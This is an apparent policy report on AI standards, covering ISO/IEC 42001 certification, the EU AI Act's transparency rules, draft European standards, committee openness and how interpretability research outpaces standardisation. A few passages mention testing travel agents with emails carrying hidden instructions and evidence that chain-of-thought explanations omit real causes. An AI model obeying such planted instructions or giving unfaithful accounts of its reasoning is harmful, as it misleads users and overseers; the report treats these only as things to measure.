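Customers can see from these names which services the management system covers, but not which model version each service uses. Google could replace the model inside the Gemini app without changing the app's name. Certification also doesn't pass automatically from a supplier to its customers. Microsoft tells businesses that want their own certificate to hire an assessor to evaluate their controls and their use of Copilot.

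### Process and product

Companies sometimes claim more than this. In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) also describes a certificate for "our AI management system", but tells customers that the certificate provides further assurance that Google's AI services meet industry standards for "quality, safety, and ethical considerations". ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum level of quality or safety for a service, so that claim needs other evidence.

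The objection to process certification is that it can take the place of such evidence. Suppose two companies sell AI travel agents, and each tests its agent with 1,000 hidden instructions. The first company's agent obeys 12 of them and the second's obeys 300. Both companies record the result, warn customers that hidden instructions may affect the agent, and have a senior manager accept the remaining risk. A demanding auditor might challenge the second manager's decision, but the standard doesn't limit how many hidden instructions an agent may obey. Both companies could be certified, and a buyer who compared only their certificates could not tell the fairly secure product from the dangerous one.

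Bisconti and Galisai give the main reasons for starting with processes anyway. They consider methods for evaluating AI immature because benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. A standard that set a product test too early might certify models for doing well on a bad test. An auditor can already check whether a team independent of the developers attacked a model before its release, and whether the company decided in advance which changes would require a new evaluation.

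They also point out that much of the risk lies outside the model. In their example of an AI system that predicts when equipment will fail, the danger depends largely on how operators interpret its estimates and whether they have learned to ignore it after false alarms. An audit of the organisation might catch problems like these that a test of the predictor alone would miss.

These are convincing reasons to audit processes, but they don't justify treating the result as a judgment of the product. Bisconti and Galisai don't treat it that way, and they want a test report or process record behind every claim, as well as test environments where outsiders can repeat the provider's measurements. Sankaran recommends mandatory risk audits because voluntary ISO standards are weak where nobody enforces them. Mandatory audits would cover more companies, but buyers would still learn little about their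 models unless the auditors also had to examine test results.

It is hard to judge how well ISO/IEC 42001 audits do what they are meant to do, because most of the public evidence comes from companies with an interest in them. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings, which could mean that its management was excellent or that the audit was easy. BSI (2026), which sells certification, reports rapidly growing demand for it. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare two teams' separate audits of the same company, or the safety of products from certified and uncertified companies.

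NIST is also working on product tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, which should make it harder to train models on the test. On 24 November 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which usually means how much a model increases what its users can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" appears to stand for "super intelligence", which NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) now uses as the heading for the agency's AI work.

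A process requirement can produce information about a product, so drafters don't have to wait for a complete set of product tests. A requirement for agents might read: "Before each release, a team independent of development shall send the agent 1,000 emails containing hidden instructions, drawn from a library that the assessor maintains, and the provider shall publish how many the agent obeys." An auditor could check that the team ran the test and that the published figure matched the team's records. The hotel group would then see that one agent obeyed 12 of the emails and the other obeyed 300.

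## "Sufficiently transparent" in the EU AI Act and who decides what is sufficient

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that a company complies with the EU AI Act. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had considered the standard as a basis for the Act's rule on quality management systems but found it unsuitable, because the two texts use different concepts of risk and their management systems have different objectives.

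European drafters could write a replacement, since that rule mostly concerns a company's procedures. Article 13 of the Act is harder to turn into a standard because it requires certain AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent", and somebody has to decide how much is sufficient.

### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 covers high-risk AI systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or assesses credit, so the bank's loan model would be high-risk. The company that supplies the model is its *provider*, and the bank that uses it is a *deployer*. Their duties do not all apply yet, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

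The provider must design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This is more specific than the ISO/IEC 22989 definition because it names an audience and what that audience must be able to do. A 200-page report on a credit-scoring system would not be enough if a bank's analysts still misread the scores. But the sentence provides no test for whether deployers interpret the output correctly, and no threshold beyond the word "sufficiently".

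Article 13 also requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The requirement to be correct goes beyond the ISO/IEC definition, which does not mention truth. The table lists what the instructions must cover, with invented entries for the loan model.

| Required information | What the bank might read |
|---|---|
| Identity and contact details of the provider | A company name and address |
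| Intended purpose | Scoring applications for unsecured personal loans |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could reduce them | Accuracy drops for applicants with short credit histories |
| Known or foreseeable risks | Refusing people because of old errors in their records |
| Where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | Each score comes with its main factors |
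| When appropriate, performance for particular groups | Error rates for applicants under 25 |
| When appropriate, details of input, training and test data | Income must be monthly and after tax |
| Where applicable, information for interpreting the output | What share of past applicants with each score failed to repay |
| Changes the provider planned in advance | A yearly update of the model |
| Human oversight measures | An analyst can override any refusal |
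| Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | Monthly software updates |
| Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | A guide to the log files |

Two assessors could easily agree that an entry is missing, unless it is required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". For example, if the loan model has no function for explaining its scores, the provider could argue that it has nothing to report under that heading.

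Article 13 does not directly protect the applicant. When certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 but not Article 86, so the harmonised standards will not define a good explanation for the applicant.

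The provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company selling the system is the first to decide whether it is sufficiently transparent. National authorities can check the result later. A precise standard would leave the company less room to judge its own system leniently.

### From a legal phrase to a test

The phrase "interpret a system's output" has at least two plausible meanings. On a narrow reading, analysts can interpret a risk score if they know what it indicates about an applicant. On a wide reading, they also need to know why the model produced the score.

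The law supports both readings. A recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, says that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. The Commission's page on the Act also justifies such rules on the grounds that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. But the instructions have to cover a system's ability to help explain its output only where applicable, which would be an odd way to require explanations from every system.

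Nobody can yet reliably check whether a frontier model's account of its own reasons is true. So if the wide reading were correct and authorities applied it strictly, companies might be unable to use frontier models for many high-risk decisions. Under the narrow reading, they could use them as long as the outputs are clear.

The Commission reviews standards using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. According to the Commission's reply, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not interpret the legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. Drafters therefore can't simply copy out "sufficiently transparent", but they also aren't supposed to say what it means.

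One way through is to write a test whose result bears on the legal question without claiming to settle it. Suppose the loan model gives an applicant a score of 80, and 24% of past applicants with that score failed to repay. An analyst who takes 80 to mean an 80% chance of default has misread the output. A standard could include this clause:

> The provider shall give the instructions for use to 50 credit analysts who had no part in developing the system, ask each of them the 20 questions in Annex A about sample outputs, and report how many answer at least 18 correctly.

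If 44 of the 50 analysts reach that mark, another assessor could repeat the test with different analysts and expect a similar result. Some questions would remain:

| What the standard can specify | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|
| How to recruit the analysts | Whether they resemble the staff of the banks that will use the system |
| The questions and correct answers | Which misunderstandings are serious |
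| How to calculate and report the result | Whether 44 out of 50 is sufficient |
| Whether the questions cover the model's reasons | Whether deployers need to know those reasons at all |

If the six analysts who did badly each handle 200 applications a month, they may misunderstand the scores of up to 1,200 applicants a month. A bank might reasonably accept this if a colleague reviews every refusal. Without that review, a regulator might reasonably object.

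Another item on the Commission's checklist is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A standard could therefore require instructions that typical analysts understand, but it should not require banks to hire better analysts.

### The split of prEN 18229

The European standard on transparency is still a draft. JTC 21 originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1, and a comment period on that combined text closed in November 2024, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for its national adoption of the draft. In May 2025 the committee still intended Part 2 of the standard to cover accuracy and robustness. It has since split logging, transparency and human oversight into separate parts.

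| Part | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Public enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | The German edition of the draft is dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | The German edition of the draft came out on 7 August 2026 |

The Part 2 project page at DIN, the German standards body, has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency. DIN issued its drafts of Parts 1 and 3 roughly a month before the dates printed on them. If it does the same with Part 2, the draft will appear around early December 2026, and the public enquiry will begin at about the same time. National bodies would then have to comment and vote before the Commission could consider citing the standard.

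According to its summary, Part 2 will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for the transparency of AI systems and will not be specific to any sector. It should therefore give providers something to conform to, which ISO/IEC 12792 hardly does. The combined draft was also intended to apply across sectors, but its summary mentioned "a method to contextualize" the requirements for particular stakeholders, domains or applications, and the summary of Part 2 does not. The text of Part 2 may still include such a method, which would be useful because a lender and a hospital can't work out what is sufficient for them from a requirement written for everybody.

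The split also puts the interpretation of outputs into more than one document. Part 3's contents list includes clauses on helping overseers interpret a system's outputs, on their training material, and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. These clauses fit the Act's separate article on human oversight, but they concern much the same ability as Article 13. If Parts 2 and 3 set different tests of whether the bank's analysts understand a score, a provider could pass one and fail the other. A dozen officials who reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 found that the interplay between standards was one of the main problems, along with the level of detail of the requirements.

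### General-purpose models

Larkspur 5, the imaginary frontier model, is not a high-risk system on its own, because the Act classifies systems by what people use them for. Its developer has duties under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities when they ask;
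- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

Annex XI requires the technical documentation to cover at least the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data sources, computing power, and known or estimated energy use. Developers of models with *systemic risk* must also include their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which would include most frontier models. The one-line document that satisfied NIST's base template for Larkspur 5 would meet almost none of these requirements.

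Most of Annex XI requires facts that a developer has or can estimate, but one item requires the developer to describe what the model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". If "parameters" has its usual meaning in machine learning, nobody could describe the relevance of each of a frontier model's billions of parameters, so in practice developers have to rely on the words "as applicable".

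The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which has fields for the items in Annex XI and marks who should receive each one. One field is for the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures. An assessor with access to the model can check that number, and two assessors should get the same result. Developers do not have to show on the form that they understand why their models give particular answers.

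Very little of this information reaches the public. The arrangement is similar to that of the hypothetical developer who gave the regulator everything and everyone else nothing, except that companies building on the model get some information and anyone can read the summary of the training content. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing more.

The Act also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and following one would give a developer a presumption of conformity. But the Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC concerns high-risk systems, and the Commission does not seem to have published a separate request for general-purpose models. Larkspur 5's developer can therefore either sign the Code and follow it, or use another method and convince the Commission that the method is adequate. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on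 safety and security, so both need another way to show that their documentation is good enough. A developer can use ISO/IEC, IEEE or NIST documents as part of its evidence, but none of them gives it a presumption of conformity with Article 53.

On this track the Commission has much more control over what counts as sufficient. The AI Office wrote the template for the summary of training content, so it decided what "sufficiently detailed" means in practice without waiting for a standards committee. It also supervises developers directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

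The Code still leaves room for interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains just one commitment in the safety chapter, which is that developers must allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risks. The report analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. No similar report seems to exist for the transparency chapter, though most of the form is clear enough not to need one.

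The Code's legal status is also open to question. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) describes a complaint that led the Ombudsman to ask how the Commission decides whether to give the Code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. The inquiry also covered requirements to report energy consumption. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) records that the Ombudsman closed an inquiry on that subject in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy data.

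The rules for models and the rules for systems both apply when somebody builds a high-risk product on a general-purpose model. If a software company used Larkspur 5 to score the bank's loan applicants, it would have to satisfy Article 13 using whatever Larkspur 5's developer had told it. Documentation of the model's size, licence and training data would help with some of the instructions for use, but it would not show whether the model treats applicants from certain postcodes differently. The company would have to test that itself.

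### Is sufficiency a question for engineers?

Critics of the Act's reliance on standards argue that words such as "sufficiently" call for value judgements. An engineer can measure how many analysts misread a score. But deciding whether that number is acceptable means weighing the applicants' interests against the cost of a clearer product, and technical expertise doesn't qualify anyone to do that on the public's behalf. *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* quotes Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, who calls it "deeply problematic" to delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body.

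Such judgements can be hard to spot because they look like technical details. Take accuracy, which Article 13 requires providers to report. Suppose two loan models each assess the same 1,000 people, of whom 100 would fail to repay:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses people who would fail to repay | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Refuses people who would repay | 10 of 900 | 80 of 900 |
| Total errors | 70 | 90 |
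| Accuracy | 93% | 91% |

Model A is more accurate, but a bank that loses ten times as much on a bad loan as on refusing a good customer would prefer Model B. If each wrongly refused customer costs the bank 1 unit, Model A's errors cost it 610 (60 × 10 + 10) and Model B's cost it 180 (10 × 10 + 80). People who would have repaid would prefer Model A, because Model B wrongly refuses eight times as many of them. Even a model that approved everybody would be 90% accurate.

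A committee that requires providers to report accuracy as a single percentage has decided, perhaps without discussing it, that both kinds of error matter equally. Requiring both error rates would be more transparent and would let the bank and its regulator decide how much each kind of error matters. But somebody still has to choose the test applicants, and the results could be quite different if those applicants came from a year of high unemployment.

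Drafters of a horizontal standard can't set one threshold that works for every sector, so Bisconti and Galisai leave thresholds to profiles. A profile for lending could set how many analysts must pass the comprehension test and require a second reviewer for refusals.

A few more specific documents are appearing. *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena et al., 2026), a specification DIN published in August, starts from the application. Because it is a German specification, it can't give a presumption of conformity with the Act. Sector profiles would have the advantage of involving people who know the sector, but those people would not be answerable to loan applicants, and a small committee on lending might well consist mostly of lenders and their suppliers.

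Defenders of the system can also point out that the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. An institution with some political accountability therefore makes the final decision on whether a standard has legal effect.

The Commission claims less power than this defence requires. It told the Ombudsman that standardisation is private and market-driven, and that the Commission may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard was properly developed and matches the law. It can reject a standard whose pass mark is far too low, but it can't change the pass mark itself. If officials treat the pass mark as technical content, they might not examine it closely.

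The Act lets the Commission write its own rules, called *common specifications*, when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use them for AI, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short and that it might issue guidance in the meantime.

There is also a practical argument for letting committees decide. The word "sufficiently" covers systems as different as exam software and surgical robots, and lawmakers could not have written a suitable number for each. Without a standard, each provider would decide for itself what is sufficient, despite having an obvious interest in the answer. A committee that includes consumer groups and trade unions is probably a better judge than the provider, even if its membership is far from ideal.

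The critics' case is strongest on who should set the pass mark. Engineers are well placed to decide how to test whether analysts understand a score, how many analysts to test, and how to report uncertainty. A financial regulator or the Commission could then set the minimum result for loans and defend it in public. The AI Office's template for training content shows that a public authority can put a vague legal phrase into practice itself, though designing a form is easier than choosing an error rate.

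### Who sits on the committee

If committees are going to make some of these judgements, it matters who their members are, and outsiders can't easily find out. JTC 21's internal platform records which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal, without consent, who said what in meetings or whom the speaker works for, unless that information is in the official minutes. This rule may help experts speak freely, but it makes it hard to tell whether a company shaped a clause it will later have to follow.

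The available figures on JTC 21's membership differ. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own sample of members, of whom 23 (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society, according to the unsigned article that quotes Vranken. The Commission says a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by the committee's task group on inclusiveness shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

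Both could be roughly right. The questionnaire's total includes public authorities and "independents", which could include consultants with industry clients. Experts from civil society may also have been more willing to answer questions about diversity. But the results are on the same members-only platform, so the public can't check the evidence that the committee is balanced.

Four organisations receive EU money to represent wider interests in European standardisation. On average, the Commission gives these amounts each year, for all their standards work and not only for AI:

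| Organisation | Represents | Annual EU grants | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

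These organisations can therefore influence drafts, and Small Business Standards has an important position. But they cannot vote when national bodies decide on a text, and the Commission acknowledges that long projects and the cost of taking part still limit their participation. A large technology company can more easily pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years.

The Commission replies that writing standards requires people who know how AI products work, and that companies will be the main users of these standards. It has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts and warn them about problems early, but do not draft the standards or vote on them. For AI, the Commission has decided to assess the finished standards with its own staff instead of the outside consultants it often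 uses.

### Access to the texts and the Ombudsman's decision

Reading the standards usually costs money. The 24-page German edition of the draft on logging costs at least €90.50. DIN's *Information technology* (2026), the 61-page German version of the ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy, starts at €155.30. Standards bodies sell documents to help pay for their work, and CEN-CENELEC's copyright policy protects those sales. Some drafts are easier to get. The Greek standards body's website, for example, has text from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft standard on quality management.

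The EU's Court of Justice limited that protection in March 2024. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission had refused on commercial grounds. The Court ruled that these standards formed part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed the commercial interest in selling them.

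The Commission accepts that it must now disclose harmonised standards that are part of EU law. That should include EN 18286, which it cited in October 2026. It is less clear whether this duty covers a separate international standard that a cited text incorporates by reference, as the draft logging standard does.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to extend this openness to the drafting stage. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, to make consultants name their clients, and to balance the membership better. It modelled these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

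The Commission rejected most of this. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also objected that expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, a rule that would keep companies that provide AI systems out of JTC 21.

That last point is a good reason not to copy the rules for expert groups in full, but a poor one for keeping affiliations secret, because a committee can include an expert with a conflict of interest and still tell the public who pays them. The Commission was mainly concerned about how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, which is a more convincing objection to giving away drafts than to publishing a list of employers.

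European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had ruled only on finished standards. The Court had not decided whether the public might also have an overriding interest in agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means of requiring more openness.

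Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026, and her office announced the result two days later. The European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

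The finding supports the Commission's claim that its review is more than a formality, although the first AI standard it cited concerns quality management and so involved no decision about how transparent a system must be. Corporate Europe Observatory did not get the rules it wanted, but the Ombudsman agreed that openness matters for standards that will play a key role in applying EU law. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit.

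When people can access the transparency standard may matter more than what it costs. Anyone can comment on Part 2 during the public enquiry, but on the Commission's reading of the ruling, they have no right to a free copy until the standard is cited, long after the enquiry ends.

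## Whether consensus standards can keep pace with interpretability research

European drafters began work on the transparency standard in April 2024 and have not finished it. In less time, researchers adopted sparse autoencoders as a leading way to study the inside of language models, applied them to a commercial model, and began to doubt what they show. If this is typical, a standard that specifies how assessors should examine a model may be out of date by the time it is published.

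### How long the standards took

ISO/IEC began its transparency taxonomy project on 15 February 2022 (AI Standards Hub, *ISO/IEC DIS 12792*) and published the finished standard on 11 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It published its explainability specification, TS 6254, on 5 September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Work on TS 6254 probably started in 2021, since the project number on BSI's *PD ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) begins with that year.

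| Document | Start | Vote or enquiry on the draft | Published | Months from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792, transparency taxonomy | February 2022 | April to July 2024 | November 2025 | 45 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | 2021 | No date available | September 2025 | 44 to 56 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | April 2024 | From May 2026 | Not yet | 32 so far |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | April 2024, in a combined draft | Around December 2026 | Not yet | 32 so far |

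The text on transparency has moved several times. CEN-CENELEC opened the combined project on 9 April 2024. Experts from the national bodies received a working draft on 12 November and had four weeks to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). By March 2026, Part 3 covered both transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a record from the Serbian standards institute. Transparency now has its own part, Part 2, under a project number that CEN-CENELEC opened in September 2025.

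These durations are not unusual for Europe. In *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, CEN-CENELEC answered a claim that standards take eight years on average. The real figure for harmonised standards in 2024 was 6.1 years, from the Commission's first work on a request to the citation in the Official Journal:

| Phase | Average length |
|---|---|
| The Commission prepares and adopts the request | 1.7 years |
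| CEN and CENELEC draft the standard | 3.1 years, or 4.4 if it builds on ISO/IEC work |
| Submission and citation | 1.2 years |

CEN-CENELEC blame the longer drafting time of harmonised standards on their extra procedures, because an ordinary European Standard takes only about 2.6 years to draft. Those procedures account for most of the difference, though harmonised standards may also cover harder subjects. Even without Commission checks, a committee would take about 31 months, which is slow by the measure used in the next table.

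| Method | First influential paper | First use on a commercial language model | First serious doubt | Months from paper to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | February 2016 | No clear date | November 2019, an attack that fools it | 45 |
| Chain of thought, read as an explanation | January 2022 | September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview | May 2023, evidence that it omits real causes | 16 |
| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | May 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet | January 2025, features that differ between training runs | 16 |
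| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | March 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku | March 2025, limits reported in the same paper | 0 |

The dates in the doubt column involve some judgement, and researchers still use all four methods despite the doubts. Sparse autoencoders show how quickly opinion can shift. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* and gave the method lower priority, partly because simple probes had done better at detecting harmful requests. In 2026 Gerasimov and colleagues found that some of the features reappear reliably, which partly restored confidence in the method.

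All of this except the 2026 result happened while ISO/IEC were drafting TS 6254, which has no heading for sparse autoencoders. The omission does not prove that the process is too slow. If the drafters had hurried to recommend the method in the summer of 2024, when it was most popular, doubts about it would have emerged before the specification was published.

### How late standards moved the law

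The AI Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply by 2 August 2026, and its drafters assumed that standards would be ready well before then. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025. They had not finished a standard by either date, according to the European Parliament's research service.

The EU then changed the law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote of 16 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Its recitals name the delayed standards as a reason for the change, along with late preparations by national authorities. The new dates are:

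- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, a delay of 16 months; and
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a delay of 12 months.

The postponement also affects which systems the high-risk rules cover, because a system already on the market when its deadline arrives comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If a company starts selling a loan model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, the model may never have to meet Article 13's transparency requirement. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Frontier models change so often that a product built on one might lose this exemption fairly soon, depending on which updates count as significant.

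In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. The extra time helps with standards only if the drafters finish them early enough for companies to apply them.

CEN and CENELEC had already taken steps to reduce the delays, which speakers in a presentation to the Council of the EU attributed to technical complexity, the work of reaching consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. To have the standards available by the end of 2026, CEN-CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed drafts to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Several of the key people involved opposed this departure from the usual process, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus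 is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

An earlier, less noticed decision may matter more for interpretability. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the technical boards stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not requested. The pause lasts until the public enquiries on the requested standards end, and working groups must deal with the comments before starting anything new. The enquiry on transparency is only beginning, so a proposal for a European standard on testing explanations would probably have to wait.

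The quality management standard, EN 18286, suggests that the committee can move faster late in the process. When the standard entered its enquiry on 30 October 2025, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish it in January 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as its adoption date and 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect as a harmonised standard. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal approval vote that closed in June, so the drafters seem to have saved this time without skipping the vote.

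If the transparency standard enters its enquiry in early December 2026 and takes the same eleven and a half months, it will be cited around 20 November 2027. Providers would have less than two weeks to apply it before the new deadline. A one-month delay would make the standard late again, and its subject is more contentious than quality management.

### Is a standard obsolete on arrival?

The case against standardising interpretability runs as follows:

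1. A standard fixes its content when members approve it.
2. Interpretability methods change faster than committees revise standards.
3. A standard that requires outdated methods gives assessors poor evidence.
4. So a standard on interpretability is already obsolete when it appears.

Standards bodies fix a standard's technical content before they publish it. ISO and IEC allow no technical changes at the final draft stage, and ISO/IEC 12792 came out 16 months after the vote on its enquiry draft closed. They normally review an International Standard after five years and a Technical Specification after three, so reviews would fall in November 2030 for ISO/IEC 12792 and September 2028 for TS 6254. Committees can amend a standard sooner, but amendments also require consensus.

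Research on sparse autoencoders changes quickly, but interpretability as a whole changes more slowly. LIME is still widely used ten years after its first paper. Experiments that change one factor and observe the result are much older than language models, and researchers still use them to check the findings of most newer methods. Ways of testing an explanation from outside a model seem to last longer than methods that look inside it, which go out of date quickly.

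The conclusion also depends on what a standard requires. Consider two invented clauses that a committee might have drafted in late 2023:

> **Clause A.** The provider shall train a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and list the features that were active when the model produced the output.
>
> **Clause B.** The provider shall name the method it uses to explain outputs and report how often the method correctly predicts the effect of changing the main factor it names.

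The argument works against Clause A but largely fails against Clause B. By January 2025, Clause A would have required every provider to produce a list that a second assessor who trained another autoencoder might not reproduce. Clause B would have needed no change. A provider that used sparse autoencoders would have reported how well they predicted, and could have switched to attribution graphs without a committee's approval.

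ISO/IEC's preference for specifying performance rather than design supports the same conclusion, because a furniture standard that sets only a load test still applies when manufacturers find a new way to make tables.

Clause B would still age in some respects. Developers could train their models to do well on the changes that assessors usually try, and a score that was impressive in 2023 might be mediocre in 2027. A later test might also reveal failures that this one misses. Tests built on planted hints, for example, became important only once models wrote out long chains of thought. Somebody therefore has to keep the test behind a performance clause current.

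The opposite mistake is to write a clause so general that it can never become obsolete. Two assessors would disagree today about what "The provider shall use state-of-the-art explanation methods" requires, even though the wording would still be current in 2040. Drafters need to separate the parts of a requirement that will last from the parts that won't, and make the parts that won't last easy to replace.

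### What cryptography does about changing methods

Cryptographers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies must use modules that have passed its tests to encrypt sensitive information. NIST issued the standard in 2019 to replace FIPS 140-2, from 2001.

An encryption standard that named its algorithms in the main text could not have lasted 18 years. FIPS 140-3 leaves them to separate documents. It takes most of its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which lets a national authority replace certain annexes with its own. NIST does this in its SP 800-140 series, where SP 800-140C covers approved security functions, such as methods of encrypting data and signing messages, and SP 800-140D covers approved ways of creating and exchanging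 keys.

NIST first published both in 2020 and revised them in 2022 and 2023 without reopening FIPS 140-3. In August 2024 it issued three new standards for algorithms meant to resist quantum computers and added them to the approved lists. It can also retire a method gradually. In 2019 it announced that agencies could no longer use Triple DES, an old cipher, to encrypt new data after 2023, which gave them more than four years to replace it.

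A standard on explanations could have the same structure:

| | Cryptographic modules | Explanations of a model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable text | The module shall use approved security functions | The provider shall run every test on the current list and report all the results |
| Replaceable list | Approved algorithms and ways of creating keys | Approved changes to inputs, types of planted hint, and judges |
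| Who maintains the list | NIST | Nobody yet |

This structure also lets drafters leave a gap where the science is not ready. SP 800-140F is the document for tests of resistance to "non-invasive" attacks, in which someone learns a secret key without opening the chip, such as by measuring how much power it uses. NIST published it in 2020 without approving any test metrics. An AI standard could similarly reserve a place for tests of a model's internal computation and leave it empty until two laboratories can get the same result.

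The analogy fails mainly because laboratories know the right answer to a cryptographic test. An approved algorithm has exactly one correct output for a given message and key, and the assessor compares the module's output with it. Nobody has a list of correct explanations for the behavior of the imaginary frontier model Larkspur 5, except in artificial cases where somebody planted the cause.

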